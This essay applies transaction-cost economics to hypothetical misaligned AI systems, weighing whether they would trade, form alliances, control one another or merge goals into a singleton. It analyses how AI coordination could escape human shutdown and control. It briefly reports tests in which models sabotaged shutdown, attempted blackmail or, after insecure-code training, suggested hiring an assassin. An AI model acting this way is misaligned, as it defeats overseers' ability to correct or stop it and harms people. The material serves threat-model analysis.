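# Would AI Agents Merge or Trade? Transaction-Cost Economics Applied to Misaligned AI

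## What it means for AI systems to integrate or to trade

Transaction-cost economics explains why people carry out some work inside a single organisation and buy other work from outsiders, by comparing what each arrangement costs. Ronald Coase laid its foundation in the 1930s, and Oliver Williamson built it into a research programme from the 1970s on. They had human firms in mind, but the same problem arises wherever two parties with different aims can gain from each other's help, and some writers on AI have applied the theory to AI systems with goals of their own.

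A *misaligned* AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose one such system, A, controls a large data centre and tries to grow a certain trading account. Another, B, has hardly any hardware but writes exceptionally efficient software, and it tries to get the highest possible scores on a set of scientific tests, whether or not the science is good. B's software would double the work A's machines can do, and access to those machines would let B run experiments it cannot run now. Each would therefore benefit from the other's help, even though neither values the other's goal. When would they trade software for machine time and otherwise stay separate, and when would they combine in some way?

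### Coase's puzzle

Economists of the 1930s described the economy as coordinated by prices, with nobody in charge. If a kind of labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) pointed out that this description fails inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because somebody ordered him to. Firms plan their own production within a market, and if prices coordinate production as well as the textbooks claimed, it is hard to see why firms exist.

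Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Economists now call the cost of arranging an exchange, as distinct from the cost of producing what is exchanged, a *transaction cost*. It includes the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, monitoring and enforcement. Coase also considered other explanations for firms and found them inadequate. If people joined firms because they liked taking orders, they would accept lower pay to do so, but most people seem to value being their own master. If firms existed because some people liked giving orders, bosses would pay for the role, whereas in most cases they are paid for it. Buyers might prefer goods made by firms, but firms also exist where buyers have no reason to care. A sales tax on exchanges between firms, but not within them, would certainly make firms larger, though Coase doubted that taxes had brought firms into existence.

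A firm therefore faces a *make-or-buy decision* for each thing it needs. A restaurant owner, for example, can order bread from a bakery, or she can install an oven and hire a baker. If she wants rolls instead of loaves on Saturday, she can simply tell her own baker, whereas a bakery may refuse or name a price for the change. But she can leave the bakery next month and buy elsewhere, while an oven and a baker's wages would stay with her. System A faces the same decision about software. It can buy software from B or produce its own, and the most direct way to produce its own is to integrate B.

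### Trading, allying, controlling, merging

*Arm's-length trade* is exchange between systems that keep separate goals and separate assets. For example, system A supplies a month of machine time, system B delivers a program, and after that neither owes the other anything. *Integration* means bringing the activities of two systems under one decision-maker. A *hybrid* falls between the two. It is a lasting arrangement, such as a long-term contract or an alliance. A and B might agree for five years on common technical standards, a formula for prices and a procedure for disputes, while each still runs its own affairs. Williamson's overview for students, *Transaction cost economics* (2009), describes the hybrid as a compromise in which the parties can adjust together better than strangers in a market but less well than departments of one firm.

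Coase acknowledged that the boundary between firm and market is blurred, since one party can direct the other to varying degrees. A department store's management can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it. In the Lancashire cotton industry of Coase's day, a weaver could rent power and room in a shed and get looms and yarn on credit, which put him somewhere between an employee and an independent business.

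Writers on AI often use "merge" for any kind of integration, which obscures a difference more important than the blurred boundary between trade and hybrid. Under *common control*, one system directs the assets and work of another, but the directed system keeps its own goals. The human model is employment. In Coase's account, a worker agrees, for pay, to obey an employer's directions within certain limits, and the essence of the contract is that it fixes only those limits. A contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and Coase cites a legal authority who held that it would be void. No such rule applies between A and B, so A could control B much more thoroughly than any employer controls a worker.

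A *goal merger* has no real human counterpart. Two systems hand their assets to a single system that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. The definition goes back to a message to the SL4 mailing list in which Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems would find merging more attractive than companies do. His version is a third AI that maximises a weighted average of the two original utility functions, a utility function being a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the goal. Call the new system C. Then

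U_C = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, while another is worth 6 to each. With w at 0.6, C scores the lopsided plan at 6.8 and the even one at 6, and chooses the lopsided plan. With w at 0.4 the scores are 5.2 and 6, and C chooses the even one. So A and B have to settle the weight before they build C. They also have to settle the units, since multiplying all of A's numbers by ten would have much the same effect as raising its weight. Dai adds that C would need a combination of the two systems' beliefs about the world as well as of their goals.

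If A has taken control of B and A's supervision lapses for a week, B will spend the week pursuing its own goal, test scores. An outsider could also try to lure B away by offering it machine time on better terms. Neither can happen to C if it was built as planned, because B's goal is only one term in the sum C pursues, and C contains no separate agent pursuing that goal. A corporate merger is a case of common control in this sense, since the employees of both companies keep their separate private aims.

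A goal merger also requires definite goals to combine, and it is not obvious that present AI systems have them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, cites several experiments in which large language models behaved roughly as if they were maximising expected utility, but also recent work that disputes whether such models have stable preferences at all. A system with unstable preferences can still sell a program or follow an order, but it is much less clear what it could contribute to a weighted average of goals.

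### Integration and absorption

Everything so far assumes that both systems agree. In *absorption*, a stronger system takes over a weaker one without its consent. Coase drew a similar distinction in a footnote, between planning that a government imposes on an industry and firms, which arise voluntarily because they organise production more efficiently.

Forced absorption and voluntary integration may look alike from outside. If A seizes B's servers and puts B to work, an observer sees one system directing another, as under agreed control. If A erases B and keeps the software, the observer sees a single system with a single goal, as after a goal merger, except that B's goal now has a weight of zero. But the two outcomes have different explanations. A and B will integrate voluntarily only if each expects to do at least as well as it would by trading, so comparing the costs of integration and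 trade can help predict when they will. Forced absorption depends on whether A can overpower B without losing more than it gains, regardless of what B expects. In an intermediate case, B agrees to terms because it expects A to seize everything if it refuses. B has consented in a sense, but its share will reflect what it could have saved in a fight, so the balance of force explains more about that share than the costs of bargaining do.

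### Bounded rationality and opportunism

Williamson's theory rests on two assumptions about the parties to an exchange. The first is *bounded rationality*, a concept he took from Herbert Simon. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) quotes Simon's description of people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". They try to choose well but cannot foresee everything, so every complex agreement is an *incomplete contract*, one that does not cover every circumstance that may arise.

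I would not count on even very capable AI systems to write complete contracts with each other, though they would surely anticipate more than a human lawyer does. A would have to anticipate the behaviour of B, which is about as capable as A, while both of them are changing the world. The deals worth making would probably also grow more intricate as the systems became more capable.

The second assumption is *opportunism*, which Williamson defined in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) as self-interest seeking with guile. It includes lying, cheating and stealing, as well as subtler behavior such as keeping to the letter of an agreement while breaking its spirit. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), an article on the weblog Organizations and Markets, uses Williamson's earlier work to contrast this with mere self-interest, where parties drive a hard bargain but disclose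 their position truthfully when asked and keep their promises. If A owes B ten thousand hours of machine time a month, an opportunistic A might supply exactly ten thousand hours, but on its slowest machines and in fragments too short for any of B's experiments.

The argument depends on both assumptions. If nobody were opportunistic, Williamson argues, gaps in a contract would do no harm. The parties could add a general clause promising to share all relevant information and to cooperate if something unforeseen came up, and they would keep it. Most elaborate contracts and most hierarchies would then have no purpose. Opportunistic parties would also have little to exploit if everyone could foresee everything and a court enforced every word of the contract.

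*Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* disputes the weight that Williamson puts on guile. It grants that opportunism is real but argues that contracts also fail for several other reasons. That seems right, and it applies to AI systems too, since B could misread an honest specification and deliver the wrong program. Even two completely honest systems would have some transaction costs, but they would not need to guard against each other's deceit, and that need causes much of the difficulty of trading without courts.

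Williamson believed that most people usually do what they say, and that some do more. He thought this was because many people are well socialised and existing safeguards already deter much cheating. Safeguards remain necessary because a determined minority would otherwise exploit everyone else.

We cannot count on misaligned AI systems having been socialised. Training is the closest thing an AI system has to an upbringing, and in a misaligned system, by definition, it has failed to instil the intended goals. Hadfield and Koh compare the developer to someone writing an incomplete contract, because no reward can specify everything the developer wants, so with AI systems "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.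 They also report safety tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude showed a tendency to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

These tests used 2025 models, and the models' targets were people, so the results are weak evidence about how one AI system would treat another. Misalignment also does not entail dishonesty, since a system could pursue a useless goal and keep every promise it made. Williamson's argument for safeguards is a better reason to assume opportunism. B cannot easily tell in advance whether A is honest, so if misjudging A would do B serious harm, B has to protect itself as though A might be dishonest.

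### Why the answer matters to people

If A and B merge their goals, people face one opponent with both the data centre and the talent for software. If they trade instead, each still wants a larger share of the gains, and the two may compete for hardware or customers. People can then deal with them separately, perhaps by paying B to report on A. Common control falls in between, because A commands the resources of both but B still has its own aims and might respond to an offer. An alliance leaves more room for such offers, though allies can act jointly against outsiders for as long as they benefit from the alliance.

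The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines, much as retirees live in a well-run foreign country, if the machines kept the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, replies that systems which can merge their utility functions have no reason to use law among themselves. People would then have no such law to protect them. Continued trade looks more promising because, as Hadfield and Koh note, voluntary trade presumes rules of property, contract and agency. But A and B could respect each other's property and still take everyone else's. Several opponents are not automatically safer than one, and a conflict between them could do great damage to bystanders.

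The same post describes a consequence for developers. Suppose B lets people shut it down or change how it works, and A does not. A would have little reason to put its assets into a joint successor that B's overseers could shut down, but if they couldn't shut it down, they would have lost control. If the ability to merge is a large competitive advantage, systems that stay under human control will have to compete without it.

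## Comparing the cost of trading with the cost of integrating

According to transaction-cost economics, systems A and B will tend to trade or integrate depending on which costs them less. Coase proposed the basic rule for human firms, and Williamson later explained which features of an exchange determine which option costs less.

### How far a firm grows

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly, but that one enormous firm doesn't do all the world's work because organising also becomes more expensive as a firm grows. The person in charge has more to oversee and makes more mistakes about where each worker or machine would be most useful. Some inputs may also cost more, for example because able managers would rather run a small business of their own than a department of a large one. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally costs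 as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A needs many programs, and that arranging to buy one costs it 8 units on top of the price. Organising the first program in-house costs A 3 units, the second 5, the third 7 and the fourth 9. A will produce three and buy the rest, because organising the fourth costs more than arranging to buy it, even though the average cost of organising all four is only 6.

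Coase expected the costs of organising to rise as a firm's activities become farther apart and more varied, and as price changes become more likely. Any improvement in management lets firms grow larger. An AI system that could supervise a thousand different projects as easily as ten would therefore outgrow any human firm, unless the same abilities also made buying from others cheaper.

Two firms may keep trading even though either could organise the exchange internally for less than it costs on the market, which seems to contradict the rule. Coase pointed out that the seller usually carries out several stages of production. If the buyer, A, takes over only the last stage from the seller, B, it has to buy the output of the stage before, so a market transaction remains. To avoid that transaction, A would have to take over everything B does, and A would probably run much of it less well than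 B. A should do so only if the extra cost of running B's work is no greater than the cost of the exchange it avoids.

Coase's rule explains where a firm stops growing, but it doesn't identify in advance which exchanges will end up inside. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, recalls Coase's remark that his paper was "much cited and little used" between 1937 and 1972. Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, also objects to Coase's most prominent example of a market cost, the cost of discovering prices. A firm avoids that cost by transferring goods between departments at a price set by formula, such as cost plus a margin. But it could use the same formula with a single outside supplier and stop consulting the market, so it doesn't have to own the supplier to get the saving.

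### Three cost curves

Williamson wanted a testable version, so he tied the choice to features of the exchange. The most important is *asset specificity*, which is how much value an investment loses if it is used with a different partner. Ordinary machine time has almost no specificity because A could sell it to anybody, while a program that B has tuned to A's unusual chips is highly specific.

Williamson (1991), in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*, writes k for asset specificity and compares the cost of three arrangements as k rises. M(k) is the cost of governing an exchange through the market, X(k) the cost of a hybrid such as a long-term contract, and H(k) the cost of what he calls hierarchy, in which one firm owns both sides. The costs obey two conditions:

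M(0) < X(0) < H(0)

M′ > X′ > H′ > 0

The first line ranks the three costs when no assets are specific, and trade costs the least. The second compares their slopes, or how much each cost rises when k rises by one unit. All three rise, but the cost of trade rises fastest.

Hierarchy starts out expensive because it weakens incentives. An independent supplier that finds a cheaper way to do a job keeps the savings, so it has a strong incentive to look for one. An employee gets little of the savings and needs supervisors, rules and reports. The same would apply to B if A took control of it but B kept its own goals. Williamson calls this kind of common control a hierarchy, and his hybrid falls between a market and a hierarchy in both incentives and supervision.

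The slopes depend on how the parties adjust to change. If electricity becomes more expensive, A can run fewer machines and B can write more economical code without consulting each other. The economist Friedrich Hayek praised the price system for making this kind of adjustment possible. But if A replaces its chips, B may have to deliver a rewritten program on the day the new ones start up. The organisation theorist Chester Barnard regarded such deliberate coordination as the central problem for organisations. Williamson argues that an economy needs both kinds of adjustment, and that the need for coordination grows with specificity. If B's program is worth little anywhere else and A has no substitute for it, neither can easily leave when they disagree, so every change of plan means another negotiation, whereas a manager in charge of both could give an order. Among human firms the manager's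 decision is also usually final, since courts generally refuse to hear disputes between departments. Williamson's *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) distinguishes the three forms by how they coordinate and control work and by how well they adapt.

An invented example makes the comparison easier to follow. Let the costs, in thousands of machine hours a month, be

M = 2 + 3k

X = 5 + 1.5k

H = 10 + 0.5k

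| Asset specificity k | Trade (M) | Hybrid (X) | Integration (H) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Trade |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | Trade |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 11 | Trade or hybrid |
| 3 | 11 | 9.5 | 11.5 | Hybrid |
| 5 | 17 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Hybrid or integration |
| 6 | 20 | 14 | 13 | Integration |

Trade costs least when k is below 2, the hybrid when k is between 2 and 5, and integration when k is above 5. If A and B could not make a long-term contract, they would switch directly from trade to integration at k = 3.2, where the two options cost 11.6 each. The hybrid costs 9.8 at that point, so when it is available, the two systems stay separate until k = 5.

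Williamson advises firms to try markets first, then hybrids, and to integrate only when both fail. He disagrees with business strategists, who often recommend integration because it makes a firm more powerful. A firm that integrates without saving on transaction costs takes on bureaucracy and weaker incentives with no offsetting benefit, which helps its leaner rivals. By this reasoning, A would gain nothing from controlling B just to become bigger. However, Williamson makes an exception for firms that already have monopoly power, and a very capable AI system might have a good deal of it.

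The curves show the costs of the three arrangements at the same level of specificity, but Williamson notes that the parties can choose that level. Suppose B's specially tuned program has k = 3. A hybrid is then the cheapest arrangement, at 9.5. B could instead write a portable program with k = 1, which A and B could trade at a cost of 5. If the portable program runs more slowly and is worth 3 units less to A, the total is 8, so they do better to trade the slower program.

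The curves also assume that property rights are clear and easy to enforce. Where they are not, firms have another reason to integrate, which is to stop know-how from leaking. A company that licenses a technique can threaten to cancel the licence, but the threat means little once the licensee has learned the technique. B would have the same problem as soon as A had a working copy of B's program.

Williamson calls the model heuristic. It ranks costs without measuring them, so evidence can test only the direction of its predictions, chiefly that integration becomes more likely as specificity rises. He reports that studies of firms broadly support this prediction. He expects firms to make mistakes routinely because people have limited foresight, and he does not claim that every firm finds the cheapest arrangement. AI systems might make fewer such mistakes, but the studies cover human firms, so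 their evidence about H concerns the cost of managing people.

### Dai's argument for merging

In *trade or merge?*, Dai makes the same kind of comparison as Coase and Williamson, though he mentions neither, and argues that the cost of integration could be far lower for AI systems.

He begins with two present-day corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some worthwhile deals because each knows things the other does not. For example, A might give up to 8,000 machine hours for a program that B would sell for 6,000. But if B wrongly believes that A would give 10,000, it may hold out for 9,000 and sell nothing. Merging the companies avoids some of these costs but increases *agency costs*, the losses from having one party act for another when their goals differ, including the cost of monitoring. For instance, a division of the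 merged company may exaggerate its budget needs, so head office has to employ people to check.

Two AI systems have the same options. Dai assumes that trading involves the same costs for them as for companies, but argues that merging costs them less. A merged company must always pay to supervise employees who have their own aims. In a goal merger, the new system, C, receives all of A and B's information and assets and has nobody with separate aims to supervise, so these permanent agency costs disappear.

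A and B still have to make sure that C has the agreed goal. Dai thinks they need to verify this only during C's initial construction, and that this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI system is running. He does not argue for this at length, but it is plausible. B could show A a harmless program while running a different one, whereas the two can design C to be easy to inspect and can watch each part being added. A single check might also be enough, because C would have a reason to keep its original goal, since it would do less to achieve that goal if it came to want something else.

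Dai concludes that any society of AI systems may voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, a single decision-making system with no rivals. The singleton would maximise a weighted average of all the original goals. The reasoning for A and B also applies to C and the next system it meets, and so on until only one system remains.

Dai also considers minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. The members of a group could each adopt the same combined goal while staying physically separate. A would still run the data centre and B would still write software, but they would no longer disagree about the purpose of their work. Each has to check a change in an existing mind, which is the harder kind of check, and he suggests that a trusted third party could help. The process might then stop with two large groups, because no one outside them would be left to act as the third party.

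### The merger in the example

In the invented example, Dai's argument concerns the fixed cost of 10 in H. Under common control, much of that cost comes from supervising a system that has different goals. Suppose a goal merger removes this part and leaves a fixed cost of 4 for designing, negotiating and checking C. The cost of integration becomes

H = 4 + 0.5k

Integration is now the cheapest arrangement whenever k is above 0.8, the point at which both it and trade cost 4.4. The hybrid is never the cheapest, because its cost starts higher than H, at 5, and rises faster. At k = 3 the hybrid costs 9.5 and the merger only 5.5. B also loses its reason to write the slower, portable program. Even inside C, that program would cost 7.5, including the 3 units of lost performance, against 5.5 for the tuned one. Cheap integration therefore encourages the systems to specialise more, which makes remaining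 separate more costly.

The hybrid disappears well before the fixed cost of integration, F, reaches 4. While the hybrid is still cheapest over some range of k, it gives way to integration at k = F − 5, so each unit off F takes one unit off that range. At F = 7 all three arrangements cost 8 when k = 2, and at any lower F another arrangement is always cheaper than the hybrid. Williamson notes in a footnote that the hybrid must start appreciably cheaper than hierarchy, or firms will never have a reason to use it. On these numbers, a modest fall in the cost of integration would eliminate lasting alliances between AI systems while leaving plenty of ordinary trade.

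Trade is harder to eliminate than the hybrid. Without the hybrid, trade is cheapest as long as k is below (F − 2) ÷ 2.5, and that range disappears only when F falls to 2. So a fixed cost of 4 is not enough to produce Dai's singleton, because two systems that exchange only standard machine time, which a hundred others could supply, would still do better to trade.

The one-off check may close this gap. A supervisor's costs recur every month and grow with the number of activities supervised, whereas building and checking C might cost about the same whether it handles one exchange or a thousand. Suppose this costs 240 units in total. If C replaces one monthly exchange for 60 months, that is 4 units a month. If it replaces two, the cost is 2 units a month for each, and even the most standard exchange costs no more inside C than outside it. But if C replaces one exchange that would have lasted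 only 24 months, the cost is 10 units a month, and the merger saves nothing compared with common control. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for systems that expect to deal with each other often and for a long time.

A goal merger is also harder to undo than the kind of integration Coase described. A firm can bring one activity inside and leave the next to the market, and Coase thought a manager has to organise work more cheaply than the market because the firm can always go back to buying. C cannot go back to buying from B, because B has handed over everything it had. If A and B are unsure how long they will need each other, they may prefer to keep trading, even at a somewhat higher cost, so that either can leave.

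### What Dai's argument assumes

The fall from 10 to 4 is only an illustration, and whether anything like it would happen depends on several assumptions:

- *The two systems can agree on a combined goal.* Dai had argued elsewhere that intelligence is not the same thing as optimisation. He suggests that a mind might first satisfy the goals that do not fit that description, such as finding answers to certain philosophical questions, and treat the rest as optimisation. Within two months, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed a further problem: two rational systems may reject a merger into a system that is rational by the standards of decision theory, yet agree to one into a system that is not.

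- *Each can verify what C will do.* B is much better at software than A, so it might be able to hide something in C's design that A would never find. A could refuse to merge for that reason alone, even if B were honest.

- *Each hands over everything it has.* Inspecting C would not tell B whether A had declared all its machines, or tell A whether B had left a copy of itself on a rented server. The order of the transfers matters as well, since a system that gives up its assets first has little protection if the other then refuses.

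- *C can manage what it receives.* If C has to create thousands of subordinate systems to do its work, they must share its goal, or C will have to supervise them and the agency costs will return. C must also avoid the growing waste and error that Coase expected in a growing firm.

- *Both are free to merge and prefer an agreement to a fight.* Human control over one of them could rule out a merger, as *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out, and A would have little reason to bargain if it could absorb B cheaply.

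- *Trade does not become much cheaper too.* Methods that let A and B verify C might also help them verify each other's promises, and cheaper communication could reduce the cost of either arrangement. If the slope of M fell from 3 to 1 while H stayed at 4 + 0.5k, trade would be cheapest all the way up to k = 4 instead of 0.8.

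## Investments tied to one partner and the hold-up problem

Asset specificity raises transaction costs once two systems depend on each other, and it can also discourage them from investing in the first place. If B expects A to demand better terms as soon as B has written a program that only A can use, B may never write it. Economists call it *hold-up* when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment that would be worth less elsewhere.

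### Quasi-rents

How much A can demand depends on what B's investment would be worth without A. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the calculation with a printing press. Its owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the owner breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth $1,000 a day.

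Once the press is in place, its purchase price no longer affects what the owner will accept. The first publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500 a day, and the owner will still earn more by staying than by switching to the second publisher. The first publisher gains almost $2,000 a day at the owner's expense. If there were no second publisher, it could take up to $3,000 a day, because the owner would accept anything above $2,500 rather than move the press.

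Klein and colleagues call the $3,000 the quasi-rent and the $2,000 its appropriable part. Below, *quasi-rent* means the value of an investment with its present partner minus its value in the next best use, whoever offers that use. The quasi-rent is therefore $2,000 if the second publisher exists and $3,000 if not.

The publisher can do this without a monopoly. Even if a hundred press owners competed for the contract on equal terms, the winner is exposed once it has installed a machine that is expensive to move. The owner can also hold up the publisher. If the owner reports a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs, a publisher that cannot find another press tonight may pay extra, and it would have trouble proving in court that the report was false. Even an openly illegal threat to remove the press can work, because the publisher would lose a great deal before a court acted, and A and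 B have no court at all.

Benjamin Klein, one of the three economists, later argued in *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009) that hold-up doesn't require deceit, and criticised Williamson for defining the problem in terms of guile. In Klein's account, a hold-up needs only an unforeseen change that the contract doesn't cover, and a gain large enough to outweigh the damage to a party's reputation. So two AI systems that never lied could still hold each other up, unless they had also promised not to exploit such gaps and kept the promise.

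### The hold-up game

Suppose B must spend 60 units to tune a program to A's chips. The finished program is worth 100 if A uses it and 10 to anybody else, so the investment would produce a joint gain of 40. But A and B cannot commit to a price in advance, so they bargain after B has spent the 60.

By then B cannot recover the 60. If the talks fail, B gets 10 from another buyer and A gets nothing. If they succeed, A and B have 100 to divide, which is 90 more, and this difference is the quasi-rent. If they split the quasi-rent evenly, B receives 10 plus 45, or 55, which is less than the 60 it spent. B foresees this and refuses to invest, so the pair lose the gain of 40.

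Write V for the program's value with the partner, r for its value elsewhere and I for the cost of the investment. B receives

r + ½(V − r) = ½(V + r)

and it invests only if this is at least I, which means

r ≥ 2I − V

With these numbers, r has to reach 2 × 60 − 100 = 20.

| Value elsewhere (r) | Quasi-rent | B receives | B's profit if it invests | A would receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | −10 | 50 |
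| 10 | 90 | 55 | −5 | 45 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

B never sells the program elsewhere in these cases. The outside buyer matters only because it strengthens B's bargaining position with A.

When r is 10, B avoids a loss of 5 by not investing, but A misses a gain of 45, so A has good reason to look for a remedy. A could pay B 20 in advance, which would leave B with a profit of 15 and A with 25, but B might keep the 20 and write nothing. A could instead promise to pay 80 for the finished program, but then B would have to trust A to pay. Either remedy needs something that makes the promise worth keeping, such as future business or a pledge that a cheat would forfeit. Another possible remedy is to change who owns the program.

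The even split is an assumption, though Klein notes that it is common in theoretical models. If B could get 60 per cent of the quasi-rent, it would receive 64 and would invest. If A were the better negotiator and took 60 per cent, B would receive only 46 and would not write the program, so A would gain nothing from its skill.

Suppose B could instead write a portable version that costs the same 60 but is worth 90 to A and 40 to others. B would receive 65 for it and make a profit of 5, so it writes the portable version. The joint gain is then 30 instead of 40. In the earlier comparison of costs, the two systems sometimes did better with a portable program because it cost less to trade. Here B chooses it to protect its own share, even though the pair would gain more from the tuned one. Klein and colleagues expect firms to do the same, avoiding specific investments so as not to be "locked in".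 They also expect firms to spend money on larger stocks and standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. For A, that might mean maintaining a second, inferior source of software as a backup.

### Five kinds of specificity and their AI counterparts

Williamson distinguished several reasons why an investment may be worth less with another partner. Five of them have fairly clear counterparts among AI systems.

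*Site specificity* comes from location. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) gives the example of a house on rented land. When a short lease ends, the landowner can charge the householder almost as much as the householder would lose by giving up the house. A long lease helps, but the landowner may still control the water supply or close the road on the pretext of repairs. B would be in the householder's position if it ran on A's hardware.

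B's own files might be easy to move. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, one terabyte takes 80 seconds to copy, while ten petabytes of experimental results would take a little over nine days. But A controls the connection, and fast copying protects B only if B can reach spare hardware that A does not control.

*Physical asset specificity* comes from the design of the asset. In the car industry, a die that stamps the body panels of one Ford model is of little use to any other manufacturer. A program written for A's unusual chips and a message format that only A and B can read are similar. An ordinary file format ties the partners only weakly, because a capable system could quickly write a converter for it.

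A and B could become more tightly bound if they learned to exchange internal representations, the long lists of numbers a neural network uses to process information, instead of putting everything into words. A new partner would have to learn what the numbers mean, probably from many examples of messages and their effects. If A holds those examples, it can make it harder for B to leave by refusing to share them.

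With *human asset specificity*, the investment is knowledge that people gain by working with one partner. Klein points out that even a miller who buys wheat has to learn which suppliers deliver on time, and the suppliers have to learn how each miller pays. For an AI system, the equivalent is training on a partner's data and the context it builds up while doing a job, such as which of A's machines fail in hot weather, which shortcuts have already gone wrong, and why A rejected last month's design.

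A person who spends ten years learning the habits of one company cannot get those years back. B could keep a copy of itself from before it specialised, so it would lose the investment in its training but none of its general ability. How easily A can replace B depends on where B stores what it learned. If B's notes are in a shared archive, a replacement can read them and take over. If B has absorbed them into its own network, A has to train the replacement from the beginning.

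*Dedicated assets* are ordinary equipment bought because one large customer is expected to use it. Suppose A adds ten thousand standard machines because B has promised to use them. Any system could run on them, but if B leaves, A may not find another customer of that size for months. Being able to copy programs doesn't make the machines easier to resell, although A's risk would be small if demand for computing were strong.

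*Temporal specificity* arises when a delay is costly. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper has to come out on time, so an outside printer could demand a high price at the last minute. A book publisher can wait for a press anywhere in the country. Magazines fall in between, and outside firms usually print them, probably under long contracts.

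Fast copying should weaken this kind of specificity considerably. If A can start a replacement for B in five minutes, B gains little by stopping work on the day of a deadline. But deadlines may also get shorter. A's trading account might lose as much in five minutes as a newspaper loses in a night, so B's leverage depends on how much A would lose while finding a substitute.

### What copying and retraining change

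An investment can be easy to copy without being redeployable. If a program is useful only on A's chips, so is every copy of it. B gains a better alternative to A only if somebody else wants the program or B can easily adapt it.

Retraining can provide that alternative. In the hold-up game, suppose another buyer would pay 60 for the program after B had adapted it, and adapting it costs 15. The program's value elsewhere rises from 10 to 45, and B can expect 72.5 from A, which covers the 60 it costs to write the program, so the problem disappears. Cheaper software development can also solve the problem. If writing the program costs B only 50, the 55 it expects from A covers the cost, so B will write it even though the investment is as specific as before and the program is worth just 10 elsewhere.

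Copying can also make hold-up worse. If A copies the finished program before paying, it no longer needs an agreement with B. B then gets 10 from its outside buyer and loses 50 on the investment. If B had expected this, it would not have invested. A seller with plenty of hardware could keep the program on its own machines and sell only the results. B has hardly any hardware, so it would probably have to run the program on A's machines, where A could copy it most easily.

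Some writers expect common standards to make most AI systems interchangeable. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that companies will buy more work from small, specialised AI agents once the agents connect through a shared protocol. (Tassilo Klein is not the Benjamin Klein of the hold-up papers.) Linking every pair of 20 systems directly takes 190 connections, while linking each system to a shared protocol takes 20. A buyer could then replace one agent without rebuilding everything around it.

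The argument applies better to access than to accumulated data. Klein and Wieczorek expect some work to stay integrated because it depends on stored state, or because it is expensive for a company to replace its system of record, the database that holds the official version of its data. Their paper presents a model and predictions but no measurements. Both also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents. Misaligned systems might also avoid a public protocol because people could read their messages. A private format would hide their plans but make each partner harder to replace.

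If copying and retraining become very cheap, specificity between AI systems will probably come less from skills and more from hardware, withheld data and control over access. That would leave A, with its data centre, in a stronger position than B. The number of systems that can write good software would also be a poor guide to whether B can leave.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up in economics is General Motors' acquisition of Fisher Body, a car-body manufacturer. Economists have argued for decades about the facts of the case and about what counts as a hold-up.

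Some of the history is fairly clear. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body's shares, but a voting trust that could act only unanimously prevented it from controlling the company for five years. The two firms also signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Fisher remained free to supply other carmakers. In 1926, three years before the contract was due to end, General Motors bought the remaining 40 per cent.

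Klein and colleagues explained the purchase as an escape from hold-up. Fisher had to invest in equipment for General Motors, which could then have demanded lower prices, so the contract stopped General Motors from buying elsewhere. The restriction made it possible for Fisher to exploit General Motors, and the price formula was supposed to prevent this. Then demand for closed cars grew far more than anybody had expected, and by 1924 they made up over 65 per cent of General Motors' output. According to this account, Fisher overcharged and refused to build plants beside General Motors' assembly plants, until General Motors found the relationship intolerable.

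Klein added in 1988 that Fisher had deliberately used too much labour. Under the formula, every unnecessary $100 of wages would have added $17.60 to Fisher's margin and $117.60 to General Motors' bill. He concluded more generally that a rigid contract can create a larger hold-up than the one it was meant to prevent.

The story about the plants was wrong. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, lists the body plants that Fisher built from 1922 to 1925, which stood near General Motors plants in places such as Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint and Buffalo. He also finds no support for the claim about wasted labour in the testimony Klein cited. Such behaviour would have been odd in any case, since Fred Fisher, the eldest brother, had joined General Motors' executive committee in 1922, and his brother Lawrence became head of its Cadillac division in 1925. Casadesus-Masanell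 and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise conclude that the relationship before the merger showed "trust rather than opportunism".

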